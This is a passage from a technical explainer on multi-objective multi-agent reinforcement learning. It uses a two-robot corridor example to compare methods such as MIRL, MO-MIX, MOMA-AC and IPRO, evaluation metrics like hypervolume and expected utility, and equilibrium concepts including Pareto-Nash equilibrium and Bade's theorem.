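1. The agents act, and the critic estimates each agent's credit on each objective.
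2. The algorithm combines each agent's credits using that agent's individual weights and updates the policy network, which all the agents share.
3. The agents act again with the updated policy, and the algorithm evaluates their new credits using the team weights.
4. The algorithm calculates how a small change in each agent's weights in step 2 would have changed the result in step 3, and adjusts the weights in the direction that helps the team.

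The derivative in the last step is called a meta-gradient, because it concerns how the agents learn rather than how they act. If θ′ stands for the updated policy's parameters, ωᵢ for agent i's weights and J for the evaluation in step 3, the chain rule gives

∂J/∂ωᵢ = (∂J/∂θ′) (∂θ′/∂ωᵢ)

In the experiments, the method looked only one update ahead, which would make it hard for the robots to escape from Slow-Slow. Throughput weights of 0.7 for both robots would get them out of Slow-Slow. But if each robot starts by driving Fast on 10% of runs, slightly more Fast driving by either one lowers the score at a team weight of 0.55, so the meta-gradient would reduce the robots' throughput weights.

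In the static version of MIRL, MIRL-S, each agent learns one weight vector, which starts close to the team weights and affects only how the agent learns. In the dynamic version, MIRL-D, a network computes new weights at each step from what the agent has observed. The agent's policy takes these weights as an input, so they also affect its actions directly, even after training. Xia and Herrmann tested both versions on four tasks that two or three simulated particles had to complete while using little energy. They trained a separate joint policy for each of 21 team weightings, with five million steps in total per task, and repeated everything three times. The table gives the average hypervolume of the resulting fronts. MO-COMA uses the same kind of credit as MIRL but has no individual weights, and the PPO column shows the best of three versions of that algorithm.

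| Task | PPO | MO-COMA | MIRL-S | MIRL-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread (cover three landmarks) | 1,512 | 1,570 | 1,581 | 1,595 |
| Formation (form a circle) | 1,975 | 2,179 | 2,187 | 2,196 |
| Line (form a line) | 1,697 | 1,959 | 1,957 | 1,966 |
| Reference (tell a partner its target) | 2,413 | 2,567 | 2,587 | 2,587 |

MO-COMA improved on PPO by 58 to 261, and MIRL-D added only 7 to 24 more. MIRL-D's additional gains are about as large as the variation across runs, so three runs are too few to establish them firmly. MO-COMA achieved most of the improvement without individual weights. Separate credit for each objective is a likely reason, although MO-COMA also differs from PPO in other ways. MO-MIX, an earlier method that trains one network for all team weightings, did worse than MO-COMA on every task, but it had to use a coarser set of actions.

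The agents' weights moved apart during training, but Xia and Herrmann caution that they could not link particular weights to particular behaviour because their tasks do not have clearly separate roles. They have not yet tested the method on larger teams or on more than two objectives.

### Shared rewards and lazy agents

Before these methods, researchers compared uniform and varied preferences in games where each agent earns its own reward. A common way to make such agents cooperate is to reward each one partly for what the others earn, usually with the same mixture for everyone. *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020) varied the mixture using social value orientation, a measure from social psychology that expresses the balance an agent wants between its own reward and the others' average reward as an angle. At 0°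 the agent wants reward only for itself, at 45° it wants equal rewards, and at 90° it wants reward only for others. An agent loses utility in proportion to the gap between its preferred angle and the actual one.

Populations of 30 agents learned to play two games about collecting apples, with five agents playing at a time. In HarvestPatch, a patch never regrows once the agents have picked its last apple. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clean a river. The table compares populations whose agents all had the same angle with mixed populations whose angles varied around an average. Equality runs from 0, if one agent gets everything, to 1.

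| Population | HarvestPatch total | HarvestPatch equality | Cleanup total | Cleanup equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

The uniformly altruistic populations earned high totals but shared them very unequally. Most of their agents worked for the group while a few specialised in collecting apples, even though all had the same preferences. McKee and colleagues regard this as a variant of the lazy agent problem and warn that a high total can hide it. With total and equality as two objectives, the mixed 75° population dominates the altruistic one in Cleanup, but the two are incomparable in HarvestPatch.

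The evidence that variety itself caused the improvement is weaker. There was no uniform population at 75°, so both the average and the variety differ in the comparison with 90°. At 45°, where the averages match, the mixed populations earned slightly more in HarvestPatch, with large variation between populations. Both kinds earned almost nothing in Cleanup. Among mixed populations with a high average angle, more variety was associated with a somewhat higher median return in HarvestPatch, but the effect in Cleanup was not statistically significant.

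### Who ranks the team's outcomes

PCMA and MIRL learn how each agent should balance its objectives, but neither learns which team outcomes are better. In the crossing test, a completed trip added 300 to the reward and a collision subtracted 400, with smaller terms for progress and time. Four completed trips therefore offset three collisions. The designers made this judgement about efficiency and safety before training, and the vehicles' individual weights cannot correct it because PCMA evaluates those weights by the team reward.

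PCMA's team reward does not have to be a weighted sum. The corridor operator who values the product of throughput and safety could use that product as the team reward. Fast-Slow would then earn the most, so a throughput weight of 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B would serve the team well. But the operator would have to choose this reward before training.

MIRL evaluates the team by a weighted sum. Whatever the team weights, at least one robot in Fast-Slow could raise the team's score by changing speed, so the meta-gradient would move the individual weights away from those that lead to Fast-Slow. MIRL trains a joint policy for each of many team weightings and keeps the undominated policies, so the user does not have to commit to one weighting in advance. If training succeeds, though, the corridor operator could still choose only between Fast-Fast and Slow-Slow.

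## How a set of undominated joint policies is learned

An operator who has not yet settled on weights needs several joint policies to choose from later, so the learner has to return a set in which no joint policy dominates another, along with each policy's value vector. Ideally the set covers the whole Pareto front. If the operator's utility is a weighted sum, a convex coverage set is enough, even though it can omit unsupported points such as Fast-Slow. The agent-specific weights of PCMA and MIRL help a team reach one joint policy at a time, so a separate procedure is needed to select which joint policies to look for.

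### Counting the joint policies

The corridor has only four joint policies because each robot makes a single decision. If it had ten sections and each robot chose a speed in every section, there would be many more. With n agents, m states and k actions per agent, each agent has kᵐ deterministic policies and the team has kᵐⁿ deterministic joint policies.

| Agents | States | Actions per agent | Deterministic joint policies |
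|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 10 | 2 | 1,048,576 |
| 3 | 10 | 5 | about 9.3 × 10²⁰ |

At a billion evaluations per second, checking every joint policy in the last row would take about 30,000 years. The number of policies grows further when agents remember past observations. An agent that makes one of two observations at each of three steps can have 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 different histories. With two actions, it has 2¹⁴ = 16,384 policies, and two such agents have about 268 million joint policies.

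### Hypervolume and expected utility

Two sets of joint policies can be as hard to rank as two value vectors, because one set may contain better fast policies and the other better safe ones. Researchers therefore reduce each set to a single number, although Felten and colleagues warn that this always introduces a bias.

The hypervolume of a set is the size of the region between a pessimistic reference point and the set's value vectors. A point belongs to the region if it matches or exceeds the reference point on every objective and some vector in the set matches or exceeds the point on every objective. With the reference point (−1,−1), Fast-Fast covers a rectangle of 11 × 1 and Slow-Slow one of 1 × 11. They overlap in a square of area 1, so together they cover 21. Fast-Slow adds the square between (0,0) and (4,4), with area 16, for a total of 37.

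Expected utility assumes that the operator will use a weighted sum and averages the best available score over the weights the operator might have:

EU(F) = E_w [ max over v in F of w · v ]

F is the set of value vectors. If the throughput weight is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the better of Fast-Fast and Slow-Slow scores 7.5 on average. Fast-Slow is not the best choice at any weight, so the expected utility is 7.5 with or without it.

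Dropping Fast-Slow therefore cuts the hypervolume from 37 to 21 but leaves the expected utility unchanged, so whether unsupported trade-offs count depends on the metric. An algorithm that returned only the two extremes would achieve the highest possible expected utility, but its set would be worthless to the operator who multiplies the two scores.

Hypervolume and expected utility can also rank two sets in opposite orders. The set {Fast-Fast, Fast-Slow} has a hypervolume of 31 and an expected utility of 5.8, compared with 21 and 7.5 for {Fast-Fast, Slow-Slow}.

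Hypervolume depends heavily on the reference point. With (−100,−100), losing Fast-Slow reduces it only from 12,016 to 12,000. With (0,0), the two extremes contribute no area, so Fast-Slow accounts for all of the hypervolume. Hypervolumes can therefore be compared only within the same task and with the same reference point.

### One training run for each weight vector

The simplest approach trains a separate joint policy for each of many weight vectors. MOMAland, Felten and colleagues' collection of test environments, includes a baseline of this kind. The collection has 13 environments, including these:

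| Environment | Task | Objectives |
|---|---|---|
| Multiwalker Stability | Walkers carry a package without falling | Progress, steadiness of the package |
| CrazyRL (three versions) | Drones surround a still, moving or fleeing target | Closeness to the target, distance between drones |
| Item Gathering | Agents collect coloured items on a grid | One per colour |
| Gem Mining | Villages send workers to mines | One per type of gem |
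| Route Choice | Drivers choose routes through a road network | Travel time, monetary cost |
| Connect4 | Two players compete at the board game | Winning, winning quickly and, optionally, one per column |

The baseline, MOMAPPO, is built on MAPPO, a version of PPO for teams. It takes an environment with a team reward vector and a number of weight vectors to try, and repeats four steps for each weight vector:

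1. Generate a weight vector, for example from an evenly spaced list.
2. Normalise the rewards, so that no objective dominates through its scale, and combine them into a weighted sum.
3. Train a joint policy on that sum with MAPPO.
4. Estimate the policy's value vector on the original rewards, and keep the policy if no stored one dominates it.

Enough well-chosen weights would yield a convex coverage set if every run found the true maximum, but MAPPO may not find it. On Multiwalker Stability, Felten and colleagues tried 20 evenly spaced weight vectors in each of ten repetitions. In the repetition with the largest hypervolume, only four of the 20 joint policies were undominated. Exact maximisation under positive weights never returns a dominated joint policy, so most of the 16 dominated ones probably result from incomplete training or noisy evaluation.

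The algorithm uses the weights to search for joint policies but keeps any that are undominated, so a failed run can still improve the set. If one run in the corridor gets stuck at Fast-Slow while others find the two extremes, the algorithm keeps all three joint policies, and the hypervolume is 37 rather than 21.

Evenly spaced weights also waste runs, since many weights select the same joint policy. Optimistic linear support chooses the weights one at a time. In the corridor, it would first train with throughput weights of 0 and 1 and find Slow-Slow and Fast-Fast. Their scores are equal at a weight of 0.5, so the third run uses that weight. It finds nothing better, and because the best attainable score is convex in the weight, no other weight can give an improvement. The search ends after three runs. *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mossalam, 2016) combined this procedure with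 neural networks for a single agent. The argument for stopping requires each run to find the exact maximum, so a run that settles on a suboptimal joint policy can end the search too early.

Another option is to treat the team as one agent that picks everyone's actions, so that single-agent methods apply. Felten and colleagues did this for Item Gathering with two agents, three colours and an 8 × 8 grid. They compared GPI-LS, which is designed to find a convex coverage set under a linear utility, with Pareto Conditioned Networks, which are aimed at the whole front but designed for deterministic environments. Over five repetitions, the two reached similar hypervolume and expected utility, and Pareto Conditioned Networks found about one more solution on average. This approach requires more computation as the team grows, because with five actions each, two agents have 25 joint actions and ten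 have almost 10 million. A central controller may also use information that the agents lack when they act separately.

All of this assumes that the agents pursue the same weighted team return. In Felten and colleagues' Route Choice experiment, each of 4,200 simulated drivers instead learned from its own travel time and cost, which included a toll for the delay it caused others. When all drivers put their whole weight on travel time, the average journey took 18 units, the worst result in the experiment. When they put at least half the weight on cost, it took 15, the best the population could achieve. So when each agent optimises its own reward, putting more weight on an objective does not necessarily improve it. Felten and colleagues know of few methods that find a set of undominated joint policies for individual rewards with unknown utilities, and the example they name requires special structure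 such as symmetry.

### One network for all weight vectors

Training from scratch for every weight vector reuses nothing from earlier runs. A weight-conditioned policy takes the weights as input alongside the agent's observations, so one network can produce many behaviours. After training, the designer runs it with a range of weights and keeps the undominated results.

*MO-MIX* (Hu, Luo and colleagues, 2026; first published in a journal in 2023) applied this to teams with a shared reward vector. Each agent's network receives the agent's observation, its previous action and the weights w. A recurrent layer carries information from earlier steps. With two objectives, the network receives seven copies of the weights so that the much longer list of observations does not outweigh them. For every available action, the network estimates one return per objective. The agent usually takes the action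 with the highest weighted sum of these estimates, but sometimes takes a random one to explore.

During training, a second network mixes the agents' estimates into an estimate Q for the whole team. It has a separate track for each objective, and a higher estimate from any agent never lowers the team's estimate on that objective. The algorithm then compares Q with a target vector

y = r + γQ(next state, a\*, w\*)

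Here r is the reward vector just received. The algorithm picks the joint action a\* and, from a sample of weight vectors, the weights w\* that together give the highest team estimate when weighted by the current weights w. It then adjusts the networks to reduce the gap |w · y − w · Q|. Searching over other weight vectors lets the algorithm reuse behaviour it learned under different priorities. Another rule divides the range of weights into four parts and samples more often from those where the known undominated results are sparse. Removing this rule made the results worse on all four measures that Hu and colleagues used.

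Hu and colleagues argue that a convergence proof for a single-agent method carries over, because the team's best joint action always consists of the agents' separately chosen best actions. Their mixing rule does not guarantee this when there are several objectives. Suppose the networks assign these values in the corridor:

| Robot | Estimate for Fast (throughput, safety) | Estimate for Slow (throughput, safety) |
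|---|---|---|
| A | (2,0) | (0,1) |
| B | (1,0) | (0,2) |

A mixing network that satisfies the rule can rescale each robot's estimates to produce the correct value vector for each of the four joint policies. With equal weights, however, A prefers Fast by 1 to 0.5 and B prefers Slow by 1 to 0.5, so they choose Fast-Slow, which scores 4, although Fast-Fast and Slow-Slow each score 5. Further training would not correct this choice, because the team estimates are already correct.

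The method nevertheless worked well in two tests, each with two objectives. In the first, three agents had to stay close to three landmarks and far from one another. In the second, a battle from the game StarCraft II, five units had to inflict damage and avoid taking it. Hu and colleagues compared the method with QMIX, a single-objective method with a similar mixing network, which they trained separately for each of many weightings.

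| Task | Method | Training | Hypervolume | Undominated joint policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | MO-MIX | 75,000 episodes | 11,081 | 40.4 |
| Landmarks | QMIX, 41 weightings | 1,025,000 episodes | 9,448 | 17 |
| Landmarks | QMIX, 101 weightings | 2,525,000 episodes | 9,792 | 21 |
| StarCraft II | MO-MIX | 5 million steps | 7,372 | 18.4 |
| StarCraft II | QMIX, 41 weightings | 41 million steps | 6,227 | 10 |

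On the landmark task, MO-MIX reached a 17% larger hypervolume than QMIX with 41 weightings while using less than a tenth of the training. The number of undominated policies is a weaker comparison because Hu and colleagues evaluated MO-MIX with 81 weightings, but QMIX found only 21 such policies even with 101 weightings. Hu and colleagues explain that QMIX's separate runs often settled on behaviours that are easy to reach, so many results were duplicates or dominated.

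MO-MIX was still a common baseline in 2025, when *Achieving Equilibrium under Utility Heterogeneity* used it. However, MO-MIX requires discrete actions, so it is unsuitable for controlling a continuous quantity such as the force of a motor.

### Weight-conditioned teams with continuous actions

*MOMA-AC* (Callaghan, Mason and Mannion, 2025) extended weight-conditioned learning to continuous actions. The agents share one policy network, which has a separate output for each agent and takes that agent's observation and the weights as input. A critic uses the weights and all the agents' observations and actions to estimate the team's return on each objective. The algorithm draws new weights at random for every episode. It trains the critic on observed rewards, then changes each agent's action in the direction that raises the critic's weighted estimate. The agents need the critic only during training.

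The test tasks used simulated robots whose joints were controlled by different agents. The objectives were speed and low effort in HalfCheetah and Walker, and speed and height in Hopper. Callaghan and colleagues tested two versions of their framework. MOMA-DDPG has one critic, while MOMA-TD3 has two and uses the one with the lower weighted estimate. They compared both versions with agents that learned independently and with separate training runs for fixed weights. The table gives the expected utility for each division of the joints among several agents, averaged over ten repetitions.

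| Robot | Agents | MOMA-TD3 | MOMA-DDPG | Independent agents | Separate runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2 | 1,967 | 724 | 1,095 | 887 |
| HalfCheetah | 6 | 1,638 | 108 | 576 | 1,162 |
| Hopper | 3 | 447 | 767 | 102 | 158 |
| Walker | 2 | 446 | 417 | 196 | 149 |

MOMA-TD3 significantly outperformed the independent agents in all four cases. It also significantly outperformed separate runs in six of seven cases, which include the versions where one agent controls the whole robot. Its results did not change significantly as the number of agents grew, but they varied so much between repetitions that a moderate decline could have gone unnoticed.

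With six agents in HalfCheetah, the independent learners found more undominated policies on average than MOMA-TD3 (21.3 compared with 19.7), but their expected utility was only about a third as high. The number of undominated policies can therefore be misleading, because a set can contain many policies that do not dominate one another and still be far from the true front.

Hypervolume must be interpreted with similar care because the reference point was (−1000,−1000). A robot that never moved would score about (0,0) in HalfCheetah and cover an area of 1 million. With six agents, MOMA-DDPG averaged only slightly more, at 1.01 million. It probably did poorly because a single critic tends to overestimate returns. In Hopper, MOMA-DDPG's critic overestimated the weighted return by 63 on average, while MOMA-TD3's underestimated it by 4.

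MOMA-AC maximises weighted sums, so it is not guaranteed to find the whole front. Callaghan and colleagues acknowledge that evenly sampled weights can leave gaps when the front is not convex, and suggest Chebyshev scalarization for future work. They also expect even sampling to become inefficient with more objectives.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Discovery of Pareto Front for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, point out that when one network is shared across weights, updates for different weights can interfere with one another, which makes learning unstable and the results uneven across the range of weights.

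A designer who already has a policy for each objective may not need to train a weight-conditioned network from scratch. *Post Hoc Extraction of Pareto Fronts for Continuous Control* (2026) presents a single-agent method that builds a front from these specialist policies, their critics and their stored experience. In five simulated control tasks, once the specialists were trained, the method produced fronts comparable to those of established methods with 0.001% as much new experience. This saving is also appealing for teams, but the specialists' stored experience might contain few examples of the coordination that a compromise between objectives requires.

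### Dividing up the objective space

To find Fast-Slow reliably, an algorithm has to search by something other than weighted sums. Röpke and colleagues' Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation (IPRO) tracks which regions of the objective space could still contain undiscovered Pareto-optimal points. Its main component is a Pareto oracle, a learning routine that receives a minimum score for every objective and looks for a policy that exceeds all of them and is at least weakly Pareto optimal. If the oracle finds no such policy, IPRO rules out the region above those minimum scores.

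The corridor shows how the search works:

1. Maximising each objective separately finds (10,0) and (0,10). No joint policy can score above 10 on either objective, and minimising each separately shows that none can score below 0.
2. IPRO asks for a joint policy with both scores above 0. The oracle returns Fast-Slow, with (4,4).
3. Nothing can exceed 4 on both objectives, or Fast-Slow would not have been weakly Pareto optimal. Any remaining point must therefore have either throughput above 4 and safety between 0 and 4, or the reverse.
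4. IPRO asks for throughput above 4 and safety above 0, and the oracle finds nothing. It then asks for throughput above 0 and safety above 4, and again the oracle finds nothing.

The algorithm has now found the entire Pareto front, including the unsupported point, and has shown that the front is complete. At every stage it also bounds how far away an undiscovered point could be. After step 2 this distance is at most 4, measured in the objective with the largest difference.

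Röpke and colleagues prove that, with a reliable oracle, IPRO comes within any chosen tolerance τ of every point on the front after finitely many queries. If kⱼ is the range of objective j divided by τ and rounded up, the number of queries is at most

k₁k₂…k_d − (k₁ − 1)(k₂ − 1)…(k_d − 1)

With a range of 10 and a tolerance of 1, this allows 19 queries for two objectives, 271 for three and 40,951 for five. Each query is a complete learning problem, so IPRO suits problems with few objectives. In Röpke and colleagues' experiments, it matched or outperformed methods that make stronger assumptions about the environment or the shape of the front.

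These results concern a single agent, and no one appears to have published an application of IPRO to a team. The outer procedure could stay the same, because it only uses value vectors. If every agent sees the full state, a single-agent oracle would also be enough, because a single controller's deterministic policy can be split into one policy per agent. If agents see different things, the oracle has to train them as a team under constraints, which is harder. Chen and colleagues' examples of constrained teams showed that such learning can alternate between extremes or stop far from the required level.

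An unreliable oracle can invalidate the guarantee. If the oracle failed to find Fast-Slow in step 2, IPRO would rule out the whole region above (0,0) and return the two extremes as the complete front. Röpke and colleagues include a correction that replays the search when a later result contradicts an earlier answer, but here the search would end before any later result could reveal the mistake.

Liu and colleagues use constraints more sparingly. Their method, C-MORL, first trains several policies with fixed weights. It then selects the policies in sparsely covered parts of the front and improves them on one objective at a time while keeping the others above set thresholds. In the corridor, a minimum safety of 3 can again lead to Fast-Slow. In single-agent tasks with up to nine objectives, C-MORL achieved up to 35% more hypervolume and 9% more expected utility than earlier methods. Part of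 its theory relies on replacing the constraints with multipliers without loss, which is not generally possible for a team whose members act independently.

### Passing sets of vectors through a coordination graph

When each agent affects only a few others, it may be possible to search exactly without checking every joint policy. A coordination graph represents the agents as points and links those that influence a shared payoff. The team's value vector is the sum of the payoff vectors on the links. In the 2010s, Diederik Roijers, Shimon Whiteson and Frans Oliehoek developed methods for computing convex coverage sets in such graphs.

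Suppose robot B shares the original corridor with A and a second corridor with a new robot, C. The second corridor has the same scores as the first, with B in A's former role. A and C never meet, so the graph is a chain. The algorithm removes one robot at a time and replaces it with sets of vectors that record its best options:

| B's speed | Options through C | Options through A |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | (10,0), (4,4) | (10,0), (3,4) |
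| Slow | (3,4), (0,10) | (4,4), (0,10) |

For each speed of B, the algorithm adds every option through C to every option through A. Fast gives (20,0), (14,4), (13,4) and (7,8), while Slow gives (7,8), (4,14), (3,14) and (0,20). After removing (13,4) and (3,14), which other vectors dominate, it has the exact Pareto front:

(20,0), (14,4), (7,8), (4,14), (0,20)

If the operator's utility is a weighted sum, the algorithm can also discard vectors that no weights select, which leaves only (20,0) and (0,20). It can do this at every step, because an option that is never the best for a given speed of B cannot be part of the best total at that speed. The designer's assumption about utility therefore determines both how much the algorithm has to store and which compromises the operator sees.

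With three robots this saves nothing, since there are only eight joint policies. A chain of 20 robots has 1,048,576 joint policies. The algorithm still processes only two neighbouring robots at a time, and with these payoffs none of its sets can contain more than 1,540 different vectors.

The saving disappears when the graph is dense. If every robot affected every other, removing the first one would require a separate set of options for each combination of the others' actions. In less regular problems, the sets of vectors can also become very large. The approach suits MOMAland's Gem Mining because workers can reach only certain mines from each village and each day's decision is independent of the last. But in most sequential problems, an agent's action changes the state that others face later, so agents that do not interact at first can become linked after a few steps.

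## Which joint behaviours are stable when agents' orderings are incomplete

An operator who controls every agent can implement any joint policy from a learned set, but agents that keep choosing for themselves may abandon that policy. Each agent adjusts its own policy in response to the others, and the group settles only where no agent prefers to change its policy alone. Stability and efficiency are therefore separate properties of a joint policy.

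The prisoner's dilemma, the best-known example in game theory, shows how far apart the two can be. Two players each cooperate or defect, and each cell gives the row player's payoff first:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| Defect | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Whatever the other player does, a player gets one more by defecting than by cooperating. Both therefore defect and get −2 each, although each would get −1 if both cooperated. Joint defection is the only Nash equilibrium (a joint policy from which no player can gain by changing alone) and the only inefficient outcome of the four.

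In the prisoner's dilemma, each prisoner has a single payoff, so a gain is a higher payoff. When an agent receives a vector of payoffs, a change may raise one objective and lower another, and Pareto dominance does not determine whether the agent has gained.

### From vector payoffs to Pareto-Nash equilibrium

David Blackwell introduced games with vector payoffs in 1956 and asked when a player in a repeated game can force the average payoff vector towards a chosen set, whatever the opponent does. In 1959, Lloyd Shapley and F. D. Rigby studied equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games with vector payoffs. According to Rădulescu and colleagues, Shapley and Rigby characterised the joint strategies from which neither player can reach a dominating payoff vector by changing strategy alone. They also noticed that such a game may stop being zero-sum once the players weight the objectives differently.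 For example, suppose one player receives (v₁, v₂) and the other (−v₁, −v₂). If the first player counts only the first objective and the second player counts only the second, their payoffs add up to v₁ − v₂, which need not be 0.

Later work extended the idea to more players and to games that are not zero-sum, under the name Pareto equilibrium or Pareto-Nash equilibrium. Lin and colleagues extend it to sequential problems, where actions change a shared state. Write Vᵢ for agent i's value vector and π₋ᵢ for the policies of all the other agents. A joint policy π is a Pareto-Nash equilibrium if no agent i has an alternative policy πᵢ′ for which

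Vᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) dominates Vᵢ(π)

With one objective this is a Nash equilibrium, and with one agent it is a Pareto-optimal policy.

### Every joint policy in the corridor is stable

In the corridor, both robots receive the same vector. The table shows what each robot can reach by changing its speed alone.

| Joint policy | Value vector | If only A changes | If only B changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-Fast | (10,0) | (3,4) | (4,4) |
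| Slow-Slow | (0,10) | (4,4) | (3,4) |
| Fast-Slow | (4,4) | (0,10) | (10,0) |
| Slow-Fast | (3,4) | (10,0) | (0,10) |

Whenever one robot alone switches speed, one objective improves and the other worsens, so all four joint policies are Pareto-Nash equilibria. They include Slow-Fast, even though Fast-Slow dominates it, because moving from Slow-Fast to Fast-Slow requires both robots to switch and the definition covers only changes by one robot at a time.

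Each robot can also randomise independently, driving Fast with some probability. Whatever B does, driving Fast more often raises A's throughput score and lowers its safety score, and the same holds for B. Every pair of independent probabilities is therefore also a Pareto-Nash equilibrium, so in the corridor the concept rules out nothing that robots without a shared signal can do.

Wang and colleagues, who proposed different weights for different agents, object that Pareto-Nash equilibrium rules out too few outcomes to guide a cooperative team. The corridor example supports their objection, since an operator who could change both robots at once would never keep Slow-Fast. The concept is more useful for agents with separate owners, because it requires no assumption about how any owner trades one objective for another. If an outcome is not a Pareto-Nash equilibrium, some agent would leave it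 under any positive weights.

Felten and colleagues' MOMAland describes a Pareto-Nash equilibrium in prose in terms of an agent changing its behaviour alone, but its formal definition is the comparison of whole joint policies described earlier. The two readings have no outcome in common in the prisoner's dilemma, where joint defection is the only outcome that survives unilateral changes and the only one that the formal definition discards. In the corridor, the formal definition discards Slow-Fast, which the unilateral reading keeps. Because the formal definition describes efficiency, "Pareto-Nash equilibrium" here always refers to unilateral changes.

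### Bade's theorem

An agent with an incomplete ranking behaves, at an equilibrium, as if it had some complete one. Sophie Bade proved this in 2005. A completion of a game G leaves the actions and outcomes alone and replaces each agent's ranking with a completion of that ranking. Let N(G) be the set of joint actions from which no agent can move alone to an outcome it strictly prefers. Then

N(G) = the union of N(G′) over all completions G′ of G

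*Generalizations of Szpilrajn's Theorem in economic and game theories* (Andrikopoulos, 2017) gives a short proof that an outcome is an equilibrium of a game G with incomplete preferences exactly when it is an equilibrium of some completion G′. A completion keeps every strict preference, so an agent that can improve its position in G can also do so in G′. Any equilibrium of G′ is therefore an equilibrium of G. Conversely, at an equilibrium of G, no agent can reach a strictly better outcome by acting alone. By a refinement of Szpilrajn's theorem, each agent's ranking can then be completed without placing any outcome it can reach alone above the present one. These completed rankings define a game G′ in which the present outcome is still an equilibrium.

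Bade's theorem requires each agent's preferences to be transitive, as dominance is, but not complete. Andrikopoulos replaces transitivity with a weaker condition that still rules out harmful cycles. Bade's theorem does not guarantee that an equilibrium exists, since the original game has none if no completion of the game has one.

Slow-Fast is stable, for example, if A ranks outcomes by safety, using throughput to break ties, and B ranks them by throughput:

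| Robot | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Slow-Slow | Fast-Slow | Slow-Fast | Fast-Fast |
| B | Fast-Fast | Fast-Slow | Slow-Fast | Slow-Slow |

A needs the tie-break because Fast-Slow and Slow-Fast are equally safe, and a completion must keep Fast-Slow above Slow-Fast. Under these rankings, A does better by driving Slow whatever B does, and B does better by driving Fast whatever A does. They end up at Slow-Fast, although both prefer Fast-Slow. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, with Fast as A's cooperative move and Slow as B's.

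Slow-Fast can also be stable when the robots have the same ranking. Suppose both rank Fast-Slow first, Slow-Fast second and the two extremes last. From Slow-Fast, a robot that switches alone can reach only an extreme, so neither switches. These robots would move to Fast-Slow if they could agree to switch together. With the opposed rankings in the table, such an agreement would not hold, because each robot would then gain by breaking it. A designer who knows only that Slow-Fast is a Pareto-Nash equilibrium cannot tell which of these two problems the robots have.

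### Which weights support which equilibrium

Bade's theorem allows any completion, including rankings that no formula describes. Lin and colleagues prove that weighted sums are enough if agents may randomise and the problem has finitely many states, actions and time steps. The Pareto-Nash equilibria are then exactly the Nash equilibria of the games in which each agent maximises a weighted sum of its own objectives, with positive weights that may differ between agents. These games always have a Nash equilibrium, so a Pareto-Nash equilibrium always exists.

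In the corridor, comparing each joint policy with what a single robot could reach gives the throughput weights that make it stable:

| Joint policy | A's throughput weight | B's throughput weight |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-Fast | at least 4/11 | at least 0.4 |
| Slow-Slow | at most 0.6 | at most 2/3 |
| Fast-Slow | at least 0.6 | at most 0.4 |
| Slow-Fast | at most 4/11 | at least 2/3 |

If both robots share a weight between 0.4 and 0.6, Fast-Fast and Slow-Slow are both stable, so robots with a shared weight of 0.55 can get stuck at Slow-Slow even though Fast-Fast scores higher. No shared weight makes either mixed-speed policy stable.

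Weighted sums reach every Pareto-Nash equilibrium, including Fast-Slow, even though no weighted sum of the team's objectives selects Fast-Slow. This is possible because each robot acting alone has fewer alternatives than the team. The team can choose either extreme, (10,0) or (0,10), and the segment between them passes above Fast-Slow's (4,4). Robot A alone can only move along the segment from (4,4) to (0,10), and B only along the segment from (4,4) to (10,0). On each of these segments, suitable weights make (4,4) the best point.

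Lin and colleagues' proof generalises this picture. Once the other agents' policies are fixed, an agent faces a single-agent problem, and the value vectors it can reach form a polytope. Every undominated point of a polytope maximises some weighted sum with strictly positive weights. Applying this to each agent gives the weights for the equilibrium.

The argument depends on randomisation. Suppose one controller must choose among (10,0), (4,4) and (0,10) and cannot randomise. Choosing (4,4) is an equilibrium of this one-player game. As Bade's theorem implies, some completion of the controller's ordering ranks (4,4) first, but no weighted sum of the two objectives does. If the controller can randomise, mixing (10,0) and (0,10) equally gives an average of (5,5), which dominates (4,4), so (4,4) is no longer an equilibrium.

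Zero weights cause a smaller difficulty, because an agent that gives an objective no weight may stay at a dominated vector. Allowing them therefore gives a larger set, the weak Pareto-Nash equilibria, where no agent can improve all its objectives at once by changing its own behaviour. To measure the distance from this set, Lin and colleagues take the smallest gain on any objective for each possible change by one agent. The gap is the largest of these gains over all changes and agents. For any choice of weights, some agent could gain at least this much in the weighted game, so an approximate equilibrium of any weighted game is also an approximate weak Pareto-Nash equilibrium.

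### When each agent's utility function is known

An agent with a known utility function has a complete ranking, and the difficulties of incomplete orderings disappear when utility is linear. The average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages, so a joint policy has the same utility whether the agent judges each run (ESR) or the average (SER). A change of policy therefore changes the agent's utility by the same amount under both criteria, so the two have the same equilibria.

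For other utility functions, ESR is the easier criterion in a one-shot game. One replaces each payoff vector with its utility and obtains an ordinary game, which has at least one Nash equilibrium if players may randomise. Under SER there may be none. Rădulescu and colleagues prove this with a game in which two players each choose L, M or R and both receive the same vector:

| Joint action (player 1's choice first) | Vector for both players |
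|---|---|
| L-L | (4,0) |
| L-M or M-L | (3,1) |
| L-R, M-M or R-L | (2,2) |
| M-R or R-M | (1,3) |
| R-R | (0,4) |

Player 1's utility is the sum of the vector's squared entries, so it wants one objective to be as high as possible. Player 2's utility is the product of the entries, so it wants the objectives to be balanced.

To see why no equilibrium exists, count L as 0, M as 1 and R as 2, and let s be the sum of the two players' average choices. The average vector is then (4 − s, s), and the utilities under SER are

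player 1: (4 − s)² + s² = 8 + 2(s − 2)²  
player 2: s(4 − s) = 4 − (s − 2)²

Player 2 wants s to equal 2 and can always achieve this by mixing its actions, so s must be 2 at any equilibrium. But player 1's utility is lowest when s is 2, and any change in player 1's average choice raises that utility. Therefore, no equilibrium exists.

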